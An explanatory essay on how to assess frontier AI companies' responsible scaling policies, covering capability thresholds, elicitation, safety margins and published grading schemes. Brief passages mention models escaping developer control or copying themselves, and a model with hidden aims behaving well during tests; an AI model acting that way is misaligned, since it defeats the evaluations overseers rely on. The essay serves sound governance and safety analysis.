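# How to Judge a Responsible Scaling Policy

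## What a responsible scaling policy is, and why good ones are hard to confirm

A responsible scaling policy is a document in which a company that builds advanced AI models sets out which dangerous abilities it will test for, what level of ability requires it to act, and what it will then do. These policies cover large-scale dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, attacks on the computer systems behind essential services, and models that escape their developers' control. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) set the threshold for catastrophe at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, and acknowledge that it is somewhat arbitrary. There is no universal standard for how much risk of this kind is acceptable, so each developer decides for itself, and outsiders have to judge whether it decided well.

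Anthropic published the first such document and calls it a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's version is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework. "Responsible scaling policy" is also the general term for such documents.

### The parts of a policy

The idea came from ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and became an independent nonprofit, METR, in December 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (September 2023), the founding text, defines a policy as one that specifies the level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling until those measures improve. "Scaling" here means any growth in what a model can do, so better tools, better prompting and further training all count.

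According to METR, a good policy has five parts. Limits are the observations that would show further scaling is, or might well be, unsafe. Protections are the measures that contain the risk today. Evaluation is the procedure for catching early warning signs. Response is what the developer does if a model passes the limits before the protections are adequate, up to and including a pause. Accountability means that outsiders can check whether the developer follows the policy, and that the developer cannot change it quickly or secretly.

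METR uses biological weapons to illustrate how the parts fit together. Someone with enough training in biology could probably build a dangerous weapon already, but most would-be attackers lack that training. A language model has the dangerous capability if it can make up for that missing training by guiding a novice through laboratory protocols in detail.

Next the company has to state in words how much of this ability is too much. This statement is called the capability threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the published policies, reports that Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, set its threshold at the point where "a non-expert malicious actor can synthesize a viable pandemic agent" with the model's help.

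Nobody can test for that directly, because doing so would mean letting novices try, so companies use indirect tests. They write questions with biologists and compare the model's answers with those of experts, or they run trials that measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Testers must also try to draw out everything the model can do, using tools, careful prompting or extra training, which is called elicitation. The company then compares the score with a threshold it set beforehand.

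If the model reaches the mark, METR says the company needs two safeguards. It must ensure that no user, inside or outside the company, can get the model's help with a weapon. It must also ensure that no malicious actor can steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could strip out the restrictions. If the company can't prevent misuse by users, it must not deploy the model, even internally. If it can't prevent theft, it must secure the weights as well as it can and build no further models with this ability until its security is good enough. A company that has both safeguards may carry on, which METR thought important because the same knowledge of biology is useful for medical research.

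Other capabilities require stricter measures. For a model that could copy itself between servers and acquire its own resources, METR considered confinement to extremely secure settings or a pause in development. For a model that could cause human extinction, METR thought that adequate protection might require major advances in basic science, and that a policy might commit the company to an indefinite pause.

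METR hoped that responsible scaling policies would suit both people who fear AI and people who think the fear is premature, because development would continue until dangerous abilities appeared and then halt. METR wrote that this depends on whether "the evaluations are sufficiently accurate". It acknowledged that the science of such tests was very new and that nobody could promise tests that catch the early signs of danger without constantly raising false alarms. It did not offer the policies as a substitute for regulation.

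METR also suggested an exception that anyone judging a policy should look for. A developer could keep scaling if it believes that its rivals pose an unacceptable risk and it has exhausted every other way of preventing that risk. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. The exception exists because if cautious companies stop while reckless ones continue, the caution may achieve little or make things worse.

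### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI a beta version that December, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Magic in July 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish such policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. In the week of the Paris summit, Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies at AI Lab Watch, estimated that half of the companies that had promised a policy had produced one, and he found the new ones vague and weak. By December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with policies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework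 of this kind, and the European Union's Code of Practice calls for signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Companies also revise their policies. METR's *Published company policies*, an index that METR says is not an endorsement, lists Anthropic's at version 3.1, part of a 2026 rewrite.

METR's comparison breaks the twelve policies into nine elements and records which companies include each one. All twelve describe safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine have capability thresholds, nine include conditions for halting a deployment, nine specify when or how often testing happens, and eight include conditions for halting development. Seven include an intention to bring out a model's full ability in tests. Magic and xAI are among the five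 that don't, even though their policies rely more than most on numerical benchmarks, and a numerical limit means little if testers may stop at the first score a model gets.

Counts like these establish that a company addressed a subject. They leave open whether it addressed it well.

### Four questions for an assessor

Someone who wants to know whether a policy would keep risk low has to answer four questions about it:

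- Does it cover the right capabilities, at the right levels?
- Do the tests measure the abilities they target?
- Do those tests, with their pass marks, stand for the threshold that the company stated in words?
- Does crossing the threshold lead to an adequate response?

Companies disagree about which dangers to look for. In METR's comparison, G42 covers only cyberattacks and biological weapons, and Meta adds only chemical weapons. Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation, the automation of machine learning research, and misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims at odds with those of their developers. A model could therefore greatly accelerate AI research without crossing any threshold in Meta's framework.

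Levels are harder to compare than lists because they depend on a baseline. OpenAI measures the help a model gives a novice against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether a model would *uniquely* enable an attack. Unlike OpenAI's fixed baseline, this standard can loosen without anyone editing it, because a new model no longer uniquely enables an attack once other tools offer the same help.

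The tests can miss abilities that a model has. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will score badly on them, even if a determined user could still extract the knowledge. Testers may run out of time, or leave out tools that a real attacker would have. Even a sound test's result depends on assumptions. In episode 34 of AXRP (2024), a podcast about AI safety research, Beth Barnes of METR described the goal as being able to tell people which dangers a given measurement rules out, which it leaves open, how to carry it out properly and what they have to assume.

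A test can also measure the wrong thing accurately. Suppose a test correctly finds that a model can answer 70% of a set of questions about failed laboratory experiments. Magic's threshold concerns whether a non-expert could make a pandemic agent. To connect the score to that threshold, someone still has to establish which steps the questions leave out, how much depends on hands-on skill, and what score goes with success. Turning a written threshold into specific tests with pass marks is called operationalisation, and Stein-Perlman, who is generally critical of the companies, concedes that it is "genuinely hard".

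A responsible scaling policy is harder to judge from outside when, as is common, the company starts with a cheap, rough test that it may replace after seeing the result. METR (2024) argued that when a model reaches the first test's threshold, it is often sensible to pause and build a better test rather than pay for expensive protection against a danger that may not exist. But the company then designs the second test knowing the result of the first, while a product is waiting for release. METR pointed out that developers might face intense pressure, and have ample opportunity, to build the new test so that it produces the result they want.

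Amazon's framework requires the development team to "apply appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a critical threshold, but an outsider cannot tell which safeguards Amazon has in mind or how anyone would know that they were sufficient. Stein-Perlman suggests making such a promise checkable by having a skilled red team, people whose job is to break the safeguards, try to get dangerous help out of the finished model. The safeguards pass if the team fails, or if it needs so much effort to succeed that an attacker would do as well without the AI. He thinks the companies are very far from being able to prevent determined and sophisticated attackers from stealing their model weights, so the honest course is for each company to say so and to commit to much stronger security if all the others will do the same.

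### Why the two verdicts differ in difficulty

A policy must hold up on all four questions to be good, so it is easier to show that a policy is bad than that it is good. A single failure is enough, and it is often visible in the text. The company may have left out a serious danger, or set a threshold so high that the harm would come first. Stein-Perlman described a "maximally lazy" policy as one with vague or extremely high thresholds, unspecified or poor tests, a response that amounts to saying that the company will make the model safe, and no accountability. Readers can recognise such a policy without inside knowledge, and he thought it would be little better than a one-line promise to deploy AI safely.

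A policy is good only if every part of it works, and readers can't confirm that from the published text, partly because some of the evidence is private. Outsiders rarely see the test questions, how hard the testers tried, or what the red team managed to extract from the model. The company may have decent reasons for this, since detailed test questions about making weapons are themselves hazardous. Stein-Perlman proposes that an external auditor review the tests and the policy, then comment publicly on whether they are adequate and whether the company's secrecy is reasonable.

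Other evidence does not exist yet. These policies consist of "if-then commitments", which are promises to take a given action if a model reaches a given ability. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, judged that capability evaluations were not on track for the role these commitments assign to them. A policy may also be unfinished. *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a written dialogue, includes the criticism that Anthropic's first policy was an IOU on the most important questions, because Anthropic had put off defining its higher levels until its models got closer to them. Putting this off may have been wise, but an assessor cannot confirm that part of a policy is adequate before it is written.

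Some arithmetic gives a feel for how quickly confidence drains away. Take the four questions and add a fifth condition, that the company does what it wrote. Suppose that an assessor has looked into all five and is 90% sure of each. If they are independent, the probability that all of them hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

or 59%. That is not much better than a coin toss, for a policy in which the assessor found nothing wrong. To be 90% sure of the whole, the assessor would need to be about 98% sure of each part.

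The conditions are probably not independent, so if each has a 90% chance of being met, the chance that all five are met could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, depending on how they are related. It is 90% if a company that meets one condition always meets the others, and 50% if no two conditions ever fail together, because the five 10% chances of failure then add up.

The same managers pay for the tests, the security and the red team, and Stein-Perlman thinks that safety at Google DeepMind and Anthropic depends more on whether the leadership will accept moderately costly measures than on the quality of the safety team's plans. If so, several links depend on the leadership's willingness and will tend to hold or fail together. But a well-drawn threshold may also go with weaker compliance, because a low threshold brings expensive duties early and gives a company more reason to avoid them.

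A made-up case shows what a common cause does. Say that there is an 80% chance that a company is serious about its policy, in which case each condition holds with probability 98%, and a 20% chance that it is not, in which case each holds with probability 58%. Taken over both possibilities, each condition still has a 90% chance of holding. The chance that all five hold is now

0.8 × 0.98⁵ + 0.2 × 0.58⁵ ≈ 0.74

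so the policy looks better than it did under independence. What changes more is the weight of a single finding. If the assessor confirms that one condition holds, the probability of each of the others creeps up from 90% to 93%. If the assessor finds that one fails, it drops to 64%, because the failure makes it likely that the company was never serious. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but the lopsidedness will appear whenever an assessor began by expecting each part to hold and the parts have a cause in common. Good news was already expected, so it changes little.

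The chance that every part of a policy is sound can't exceed the chance that its least certain part is, whether or not the parts depend on one another. An assessor who gives the tests an even chance of measuring the right thing can't give the whole policy more than a 50% chance of being sound, however good the rest of it is. Averaging scores across several criteria hides this limit. Multiplying them avoids the problem, an option Alaga and colleagues raise in a footnote to their grading scheme.

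### When a fault is not fatal

Parts of a policy can make up for each other, so the chain overstates the case by treating every link as either whole or broken. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its true ability reaches 80 on some scale, and a company's testers only ever bring out three quarters of what a model can do. The dangerous model will score 60. The company will miss it if its threshold for acting is 70, but will catch it with the same test if the threshold is 50. A test that looks too weak on its own may therefore be tolerable when paired with a low threshold.

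Lowering the mark to 50 causes the false alarms that worried METR, because a model whose true ability is only 67 also triggers the response. It also requires someone to know roughly how far the tests fall short. If the testers bring out half of the model's ability instead of three quarters, the dangerous model scores 40, which is still below the mark. Nor will lowering the mark reliably fix a test that measures the wrong ability.

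Strong safeguards can compensate for imprecise tests. A company that put strong protections against weapons misuse on every model it released would have much less to fear from failing to notice that a model had crossed a threshold. But if a company has no adequate safeguards and will not stop, better testing only gives it earlier notice of a danger it won't act on. I therefore think a missing response is the most serious fault a policy can have, while an imprecise test is often forgivable.

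What a company does can also differ from what its policy says. In early 2025 Stein-Perlman called OpenAI's policy vague on thresholds, tests and responses, and he did not consider Google DeepMind's policy really a commitment. Yet he said both companies' tests had been "almost-decent" in practice. Someone who read only the two policies would have rated both companies too low on testing.

How far this should count in a policy's favour is less clear. One commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay defending the idea, lists what a good policy would contain, including named test scores tied to named countermeasures, reasons to expect the countermeasures to work, and clear evidence that the tests will exist and be conservative enough. The reply was that the first policies lacked these things because they are hard to write, not because anyone was reckless. That seems a fair defence of the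 people involved, but it is a weaker defence of a policy, because a company that tests well without committing to do so can stop at any time, and nobody outside could show that it had broken a promise.

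## Grading the published texts

In late 2023, when Anthropic was still the only company with a responsible scaling policy, two researchers judged the idea by different standards and reached opposite verdicts. Evan Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy, compared the idea with the pause in AI development that campaigners wanted. Siméon Campos, who worked on AI standards at European and international bodies, compared it with risk management in nuclear power and other dangerous industries.

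### Conditional pause or risk management

Hubinger argued that anyone who calls for a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and would do better to campaign for companies to write that condition into their policies. He sympathised with people who want an indefinite stop but thought it unrealistic for the time being. He expected that even a full stop would most likely come through policies whose thresholds nobody could meet.

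Hubinger's plan relied on the difference between capability evaluations and safety evaluations. A capability evaluation measures what a model could do if it tried, and he thought testers could measure this reliably if they gave the model further training and engineered the tests carefully. A safety evaluation measures what a model would try to do, which is much harder to establish because a model with bad aims might behave well during the test. While models are too weak to do great damage, capability evaluations are mostly enough. For models that might be able to seize control from humans, nobody knew what evidence of safety would suffice, so Hubinger wanted every policy to openly leave that part blank. Researchers would fill it in once they understood a model's internal workings well enough to rule out hidden aims. Until then, the companies would be stuck and have a reason to move people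 and money from scaling into that research.

Much of Hubinger's case was political. Companies give up possible future income more readily than present income, so they may accept strict rules for models they haven't built yet. People who doubt that AI will ever become dangerous can accept the rules too, since they expect them never to apply. Once most companies have adopted such rules voluntarily, a government has an obvious reason to compel the rest. Hubinger thought it mattered little which dangers the companies tested for, because he expected dangerous abilities to rise together. He said that researchers could check whether they do. If they don't, a policy that met his standards could still miss a danger.

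A commenter who defended that year's open letter calling for a pause objected to the word "until". The commenter argued that a company that pauses until it believes its models are safe faces the same competitive pressure that drives scaling, both to avoid pausing and to end any pause quickly. The commenter wanted companies to have to prove safety to an outside body before continuing, with no presumption that they would ever succeed.

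Campos started from the premise that risk management should show that a risk is below a level chosen beforehand, in both likelihood and severity, so "we don't know" counts as a failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designs to keep the theoretical frequency of core damage to once in 10,000 years, and the best operating plants manage about once in a million. Engineers can make such claims because they know how a reactor works and how it can fail. Nobody can yet make them about a large language model. The standard procedure is to set the tolerable level, list what could go wrong, estimate the likelihood and severity of each item, reduce the risks until they are tolerable, monitor them, and report to the people exposed. Campos thought that capability evaluations belonged to the monitoring step, and that companies were using them in place of the earlier steps.

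Campos's main complaint was that the policies put no numbers on risk. Anthropic's first policy called it unlikely that a model at ASL-3, the third of its safety levels, could survive on its own in the outside world. Campos pointed out that "unlikely" might mean one in ten or one in a thousand. METR had suggested treating a model as dangerous if it could make most people with a life sciences degree as good at developing bioweapons as unaided specialists with PhDs. Campos asked whether it would be fine for a model to do this for only 10% of them. Nobody can answer that without first deciding how much risk is acceptable.

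He also found no systematic search for dangers that the companies had not already thought of. The engineers at Chernobyl had not believed their accident was possible, and at Fukushima many things went wrong at once. He also criticized the exception METR had suggested for a developer that thinks its rivals are worse. He called it the white knight clause and thought it left the commitments with no force, because every company believes it is one of the good ones. Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version.

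Campos proposed that an independent body choose a panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI experts to assess whether a policy keeps risk low. The panel would estimate, for instance, the yearly chance that a hostile state steals an ASL-3 model and the chance that someone then uses it to build a weapon, and the body would publish the results. When he asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew, they put the yearly chance of human extinction from such a model above 1%, and in some cases as high as 5%. An informal poll of acquaintances is weak evidence about the risk itself, but it shows that informed readers could believe that a policy presented as adequate still permitted an enormous risk.

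Hubinger replied that he also thought the existing policies insufficient, and that their real disagreement was over what would happen if such policies became law. He believed this would make stronger laws easier to pass later, because legislators would keep having reasons to return to the subject as AI became more important to the economy. Campos expected companies to lobby for a weak version, policymakers not to notice that it was weak, and dangerous models to arrive before anyone could revise the law.

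Events since then have partly supported both Hubinger and Campos. California and the European Union built rules around the companies' policies, as Hubinger hoped. But reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own. In some cases the companies made a pause depend on what competitors do, so the white knight clause has in effect spread. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), took the report to suggest that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement, which is close to what Campos feared.

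Hubinger's standard is hard to apply to a document because whether a policy leads to better law depends on politics. Campos and his colleagues later turned his standard into a list of things to look for.

### A rubric for expert graders

Before that, Alaga and colleagues published a rubric for governments, researchers and civil society to use. It has seven criteria in three categories. Effectiveness is whether the policy would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, adherence is whether the company will follow it, and assurance is whether outsiders can tell. Twenty-one indicators make the criteria more concrete.

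| Category | Criterion | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Difficulty, competence, resources |
| Adherence | Compliance | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Access to resources, autonomy |
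| Assurance | Transparency | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Expert review, implementation audits |

Experts grade credibility by looking for an argument that the company's threat models, thresholds, tests and safeguards will keep risk low, and for evidence that supports the argument. Agreement among experts also counts, but less, because experts can share a bias. A policy does not earn a high grade just by matching the best practice in the industry. Alaga and colleagues allow that the ideal policy might be to train no frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe.

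Feasibility can conflict with credibility. A policy that promises protection beyond the reach of present technology might be very safe if the company kept to it, but it loses marks because the company may be unable to deliver that protection. Graders may also decide that an extra layer of protection, though it makes a policy more robust, reduces risk too little to justify the added burden.

A policy gets a grade from A to F on each criterion. An A means the policy fully satisfies the criterion, any further improvement would be marginal, and the company's effort clearly matches the stakes. A C means the policy gets the core right but has notable gaps, and the effort falls just short of what the stakes require. An F means the policy fails the criterion completely and needs work in almost every part.

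Alaga and colleagues describe three ways of collecting the grades:

- In a survey, independent experts grade each criterion and can add their reasons. More than 20 participants would be preferable, though few people have the expertise. This is the cheapest method, but a fixed questionnaire leaves little room for discussion.
- In a Delphi study, the experts fill in the survey, read anonymous summaries of one another's reasons, discuss them in a workshop and may then change their grades. They may learn from better arguments, or drift towards whoever has the biggest reputation.
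- In an audit, the graders see confidential material, interview staff and may watch safety tests. This takes longest, and it depends on the company's full cooperation.

"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" describes audits as particularly useful for judging credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment. A reader with only the published text is well placed to grade just the other three criteria, which are robustness, transparency and external scrutiny. Even on robustness, the reader must take the company's word that it does any stress-testing.

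The grades printed in the rubric are for five hypothetical policies, so nobody should cite them as verdicts on real companies. Alaga and colleagues list six limits of the rubric. Graders can identify a weakness without learning what commitment would fix it. The rubric's central ideas are hard to measure, so two graders may disagree. Few people know enough to grade credibility or robustness. The criteria probably leave something out, the middle grades are hard to tell apart, and all seven criteria count equally, although some probably matter more than others. Alaga and colleagues write that a policy with an F for both effectiveness criteria and an A for everything else would deserve no praise, which is one reason they advise against a single overall grade.

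### Twelve policies on sixty-five criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, did produce overall scores, for all twelve companies that had published a policy. They carried out the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. Campos is one of them, and they took their criteria from an earlier paper of his that adapts practice in aviation, nuclear power and banking. Their 65 criteria fall into four dimensions:

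- Risk identification covers how a company classifies known dangers, looks for new ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, and what measurable signs of danger and of adequate protection follow from that.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves, the evidence that they work and the monitoring afterwards.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can challenge the decision, who audits it and what the public learns.

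The graders gave each company 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. The steps are smaller at the ends because the graders wanted to separate a passing mention from silence. A company that "may consider" doing something scores lower than one that says it will. One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept, in words if not in numbers. Meta received 75% on it for listing the catastrophic outcomes it means to prevent in each area. Google DeepMind received 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms.

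One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. They weighted the criteria by how important they thought each one was and gave the four dimensions equal weight. They published 780 scores, one for each company on each criterion, each with their reasons, the relevant quotations and a suggested improvement, so a reader who disputes a score can look up the passage behind it.

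| Dimension | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind | Cohere (last) | Median of the twelve | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 26% | 32% | 17% | 23% | 22% | 7% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 18% | 27% | 21% | 5% | 17% | 39% |
| Treatment | 41% | 38% | 24% | 20% | 27% | 12% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 15% | 12% | 7% | 20% | 75% |
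| Overall | 34% | 33% | 24% | 21% | 20% | 8% | 18% | 54% |

Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11% and Naver 10%, which placed them between Google DeepMind and Cohere. The last column shows a hypothetical policy, which Stelling and colleagues built by taking the highest score any company received on each criterion and combining them with the usual weights. A company could therefore score triple the median by copying commitments that other companies have already made. The gap is widest in governance, where other industries have ready-made arrangements such as risk committees and internal audits. In analysis and evaluation, the combined policy gets only 39%, so copying would not be enough and someone has to work out the methods.

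The 34% score for Anthropic's policy is relative to what a mature industry might do after decades of practice, and is not a measure of how much risk the policy removes. Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

Two of Campos's complaints from 2023 still held. No company stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, and all twelve scored 10% or less on committing to a process for finding new kinds of risk. Campos helped design the grading scheme, so the low marks don't independently support his standard, but anyone can confirm the omissions by reading the texts.

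G42's third place needs more careful interpretation because SaferAI helped write its policy, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. G42 scored 90% for having a risk committee of managers, where no other company exceeded 25%, and 90% for its commitment to yearly external audits. Even with fair marking, a policy written with a group's advice will tend to contain what that group looks for, so it would score well on the group's criteria whether or not it was safer than its rivals.

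### Changing the weights

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes from giving the four dimensions 25% each. Suppose that a grader thinks identification and analysis matter more, since a safeguard is no use against a danger that nobody has noticed, and gives them 30% each, leaving 20% each for treatment and governance. The two policies then score

Anthropic: 0.3 × 26 + 0.3 × 21 + 0.2 × 41 + 0.2 × 49 = 32.1

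OpenAI: 0.3 × 32 + 0.3 × 28 + 0.2 × 38 + 0.2 × 35 = 32.6

and OpenAI comes first, although neither company has changed a word. They draw level when identification and analysis carry about 28.3% each, so moving just over three points of weight onto each of them is enough. Risk management gives no reason to prefer 25% to 29%, and "Anthropic has the best policy" is therefore not something these scores can establish.

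Multiplying the dimensions together instead of averaging them also reverses the order:

Anthropic: 0.26 × 0.21 × 0.41 × 0.49 ≈ 0.0110

OpenAI: 0.32 × 0.28 × 0.38 × 0.35 ≈ 0.0119

OpenAI gains because its lowest score is 28%, while Anthropic's is 21%. Alaga and colleagues sketch a formula for an overall grade in which a grader multiplies each category's score by its own weight, then multiplies the results together. The weights can't change the ranking because every policy's total is multiplied by the same three weights. To make effectiveness count for more, a grader would have to raise its score to a power, for instance by squaring it.

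Anthropic scored higher than seven of the other eleven companies on all four dimensions, so reweighting the dimensions could not put Cohere, Naver, Magic, NVIDIA, Amazon, Microsoft or G42 ahead of it. Reweighting individual criteria within a dimension still might. A reader can rely on large gaps that appear in every dimension, but not on a one-point difference in the total.

### The 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Only one of the domains covers the companies' policies, and its four indicators are SaferAI's four dimensions. The institute also drew on SaferAI's evidence but left the grading to a panel of seven academics and governance specialists. Each panelist graded the domains they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then converted the letter grades to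 numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

Anthropic received a B- for its policy, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Anthropic thus scored 34% under one method and a B- under the other, although both covered the same four subjects. Part of the difference may come from the text itself, because Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which Anthropic has since replaced, while SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. But the graders also differed on what full marks would require, so neither figure means much without its scale.

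Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud finished only one step below xAI, although xAI has a published policy and they do not. Reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams. The policy grade therefore partly reflects things about the company other than its policy, and readers cannot tell how much. Google DeepMind and Meta also changed places. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead because it commits more firmly to modelling how harm could occur and to monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind often says only that it may act. They note that Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, which counts research and other conduct, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

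Graders can treat one arrangement as both a strength and a weakness. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for having such a committee but 50% for the committee's power to challenge management, since the leaders can decide without it. The institute's reviewers also criticized the leaders' power to override the group, and the institute advises OpenAI to abolish that power.

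The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, can't verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are true. It can't assess what they spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. It also concedes that letting experts choose their own weightings can make their grades less consistent. Outsiders can't measure how consistent the grades are, because the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. A C could come from a panel that agrees on a C or from one split between A and F. Alaga and colleagues had suggested that a survey report could include the spread of grades along with the average.

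Letter grades also make the boundaries between scores look sharper than the numbers justify. The institute listed OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 as a C+ in its text but as a C in its table, and Axios reported the C.

### What a score is evidence of

Grading is most reliable at finding missing commitments. All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference, so any of them could suppress an unwelcome result without breaking its word. Seven scored 10% or less on saying how often they test their models, although Anthropic received full marks for a schedule tied to both elapsed time and computing power. Once one company has made a commitment, it is hard for the others to claim that it can't be done. Omissions can also matter legally. Stelling and colleagues report that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each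 violation of its own policy, but the state can't enforce a promise the company never made. It is still unclear what counts as a violation.

A company may do more than it writes down, and Stelling and colleagues accept that careful companies with brief documents may score too low. They answer that their criteria cover practices a company ought to document publicly, and that any legal exposure from doing so is the accountability that policies exist to provide. This is a good reason not to give credit for practices nobody can see, but it does not show that those practices are absent.

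High scores are weaker evidence, because Stelling and colleagues assess whether a company commits to a process, not whether the process is good. Two companies might each promise to withhold a model if, in a trial, it enables more than a set share of novices to complete a dangerous laboratory task, with the first setting the share at 10% and the second at 90%. A grader looking for a numerical threshold would give them the same mark, even though the second could release a model that helped most of the novices succeed.

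Among the real policies, Amazon's scored highest for protecting models from theft, at 74%, partly because it describes the company's security arrangements over nearly three pages and names its encryption standards. xAI's less informative statement that it has implemented "appropriate information security standards" earned zero. Amazon's score does not show whether the company could keep out a determined government. Amazon also scored highest for evidence that its security measures were sufficient, but with only 50%.

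Publishing grades may also change what companies write. Stelling and colleagues recognise that a company might make strong commitments mainly for its reputation, and it can raise its score by editing a document without changing its practices. Fines for breaking a written policy encourage weaker commitments, since a cautious lawyer would prefer "may" to "will". A score could therefore rise because of better public relations or fall because of legal advice. Stelling and colleagues found several revisions that weakened a commitment without a clear justification, and they point out that outsiders struggle to tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat when the company doesn't publicly explain its changes.

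xAI's policy shows how much a grader can miss by reading only the text. A draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released its model Grok 4 without the published test results that it had committed to providing, and the model's performance in cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. The final policy, published that August, no longer contained them. Someone comparing the two versions would notice that the numbers had gone, but would need Grok 4's test results to learn that the model had already passed them.

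## Anthropic's 2023 buffer and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

A company that keeps numerical thresholds in its policy, unlike xAI, still has to decide how far below the danger level to set them. A test that triggers action only once a model is dangerous is too late, because models improve between rounds of testing, testers miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards take time to build. The safety margin, the gap between the result that triggers action and the danger level, has to be wide enough to cover all three combined.

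In 2023 Anthropic put a number on its margin. Google DeepMind describes its own only in words.

### A sixfold margin

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models for the next level of dangerous ability every three months and whenever their effective compute had grown fourfold, even during a training run. It aimed to make the tests trigger while a model would still need six times its current effective compute to reach that level.

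Effective compute is roughly the computing power a company would have needed to train a model if its training methods had never improved. If better methods let one unit of computing power do what used to take four, effective compute quadruples even though the company uses no more computing power. Nobody can measure effective compute directly, so Anthropic inferred it from how capable its models were, such as how well they predicted text they had not seen before.

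The margin had to be larger than the interval between tests because a model might fall just short of triggering one. By the next test it could have four times the effective compute, which leaves a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 before the danger level. Anthropic wanted that remainder so that training could continue during the tests, which are slow because testers may have to give the model extra training first. Any ability the testers miss also reduces that remainder. If they leave out a technique that improves a model as much as doubling its effective compute, the total is 4 × 2 = 8, which is more than 6, so the model can be past the danger level by the next test.

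Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet put an upper limit on what a model can do. It therefore treated a model as having any ability that further work could draw out for less than 1% of the original training cost, since someone who stole the model could afford that much.

To allow time to build safeguards, Anthropic promised to pause training if a test triggered before the required protections were ready. It would then work out how dangerous the model was. If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write a new one and update its published policy before resuming. If the model was close to the danger level, training would stay paused until the protections were ready. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and senior staff, including the chief executive and the head of information security, would consider deleting them.

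### Anthropic's review of its first year

In an October 2024 review that is still on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic found four shortfalls in how it had followed version 1.0 and judged that each had posed minimal risk.

Anthropic finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It said the testers had used the time to improve their elicitation, and it extended the testing interval to six months so they would not have to rush.

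Some of the tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N, in which the model tries a task several times and the testers keep the best attempt, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which they ask the model to reason step by step before it answers. Leaving these out can make a large difference. Suppose that a model succeeds at a task on 20% of its attempts. If ten attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

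1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

or 89%. Version 1.0 set the pass mark for its tests of autonomy at a 50% success rate across the tasks, so a model like this would fall far short on single attempts and clear the mark easily on the best of ten. The real gain is usually smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and someone has to recognise the attempt that worked. Anthropic thought it unlikely that its tests had missed much. The review gives no scores from a retest with the techniques added, which would have settled the matter.

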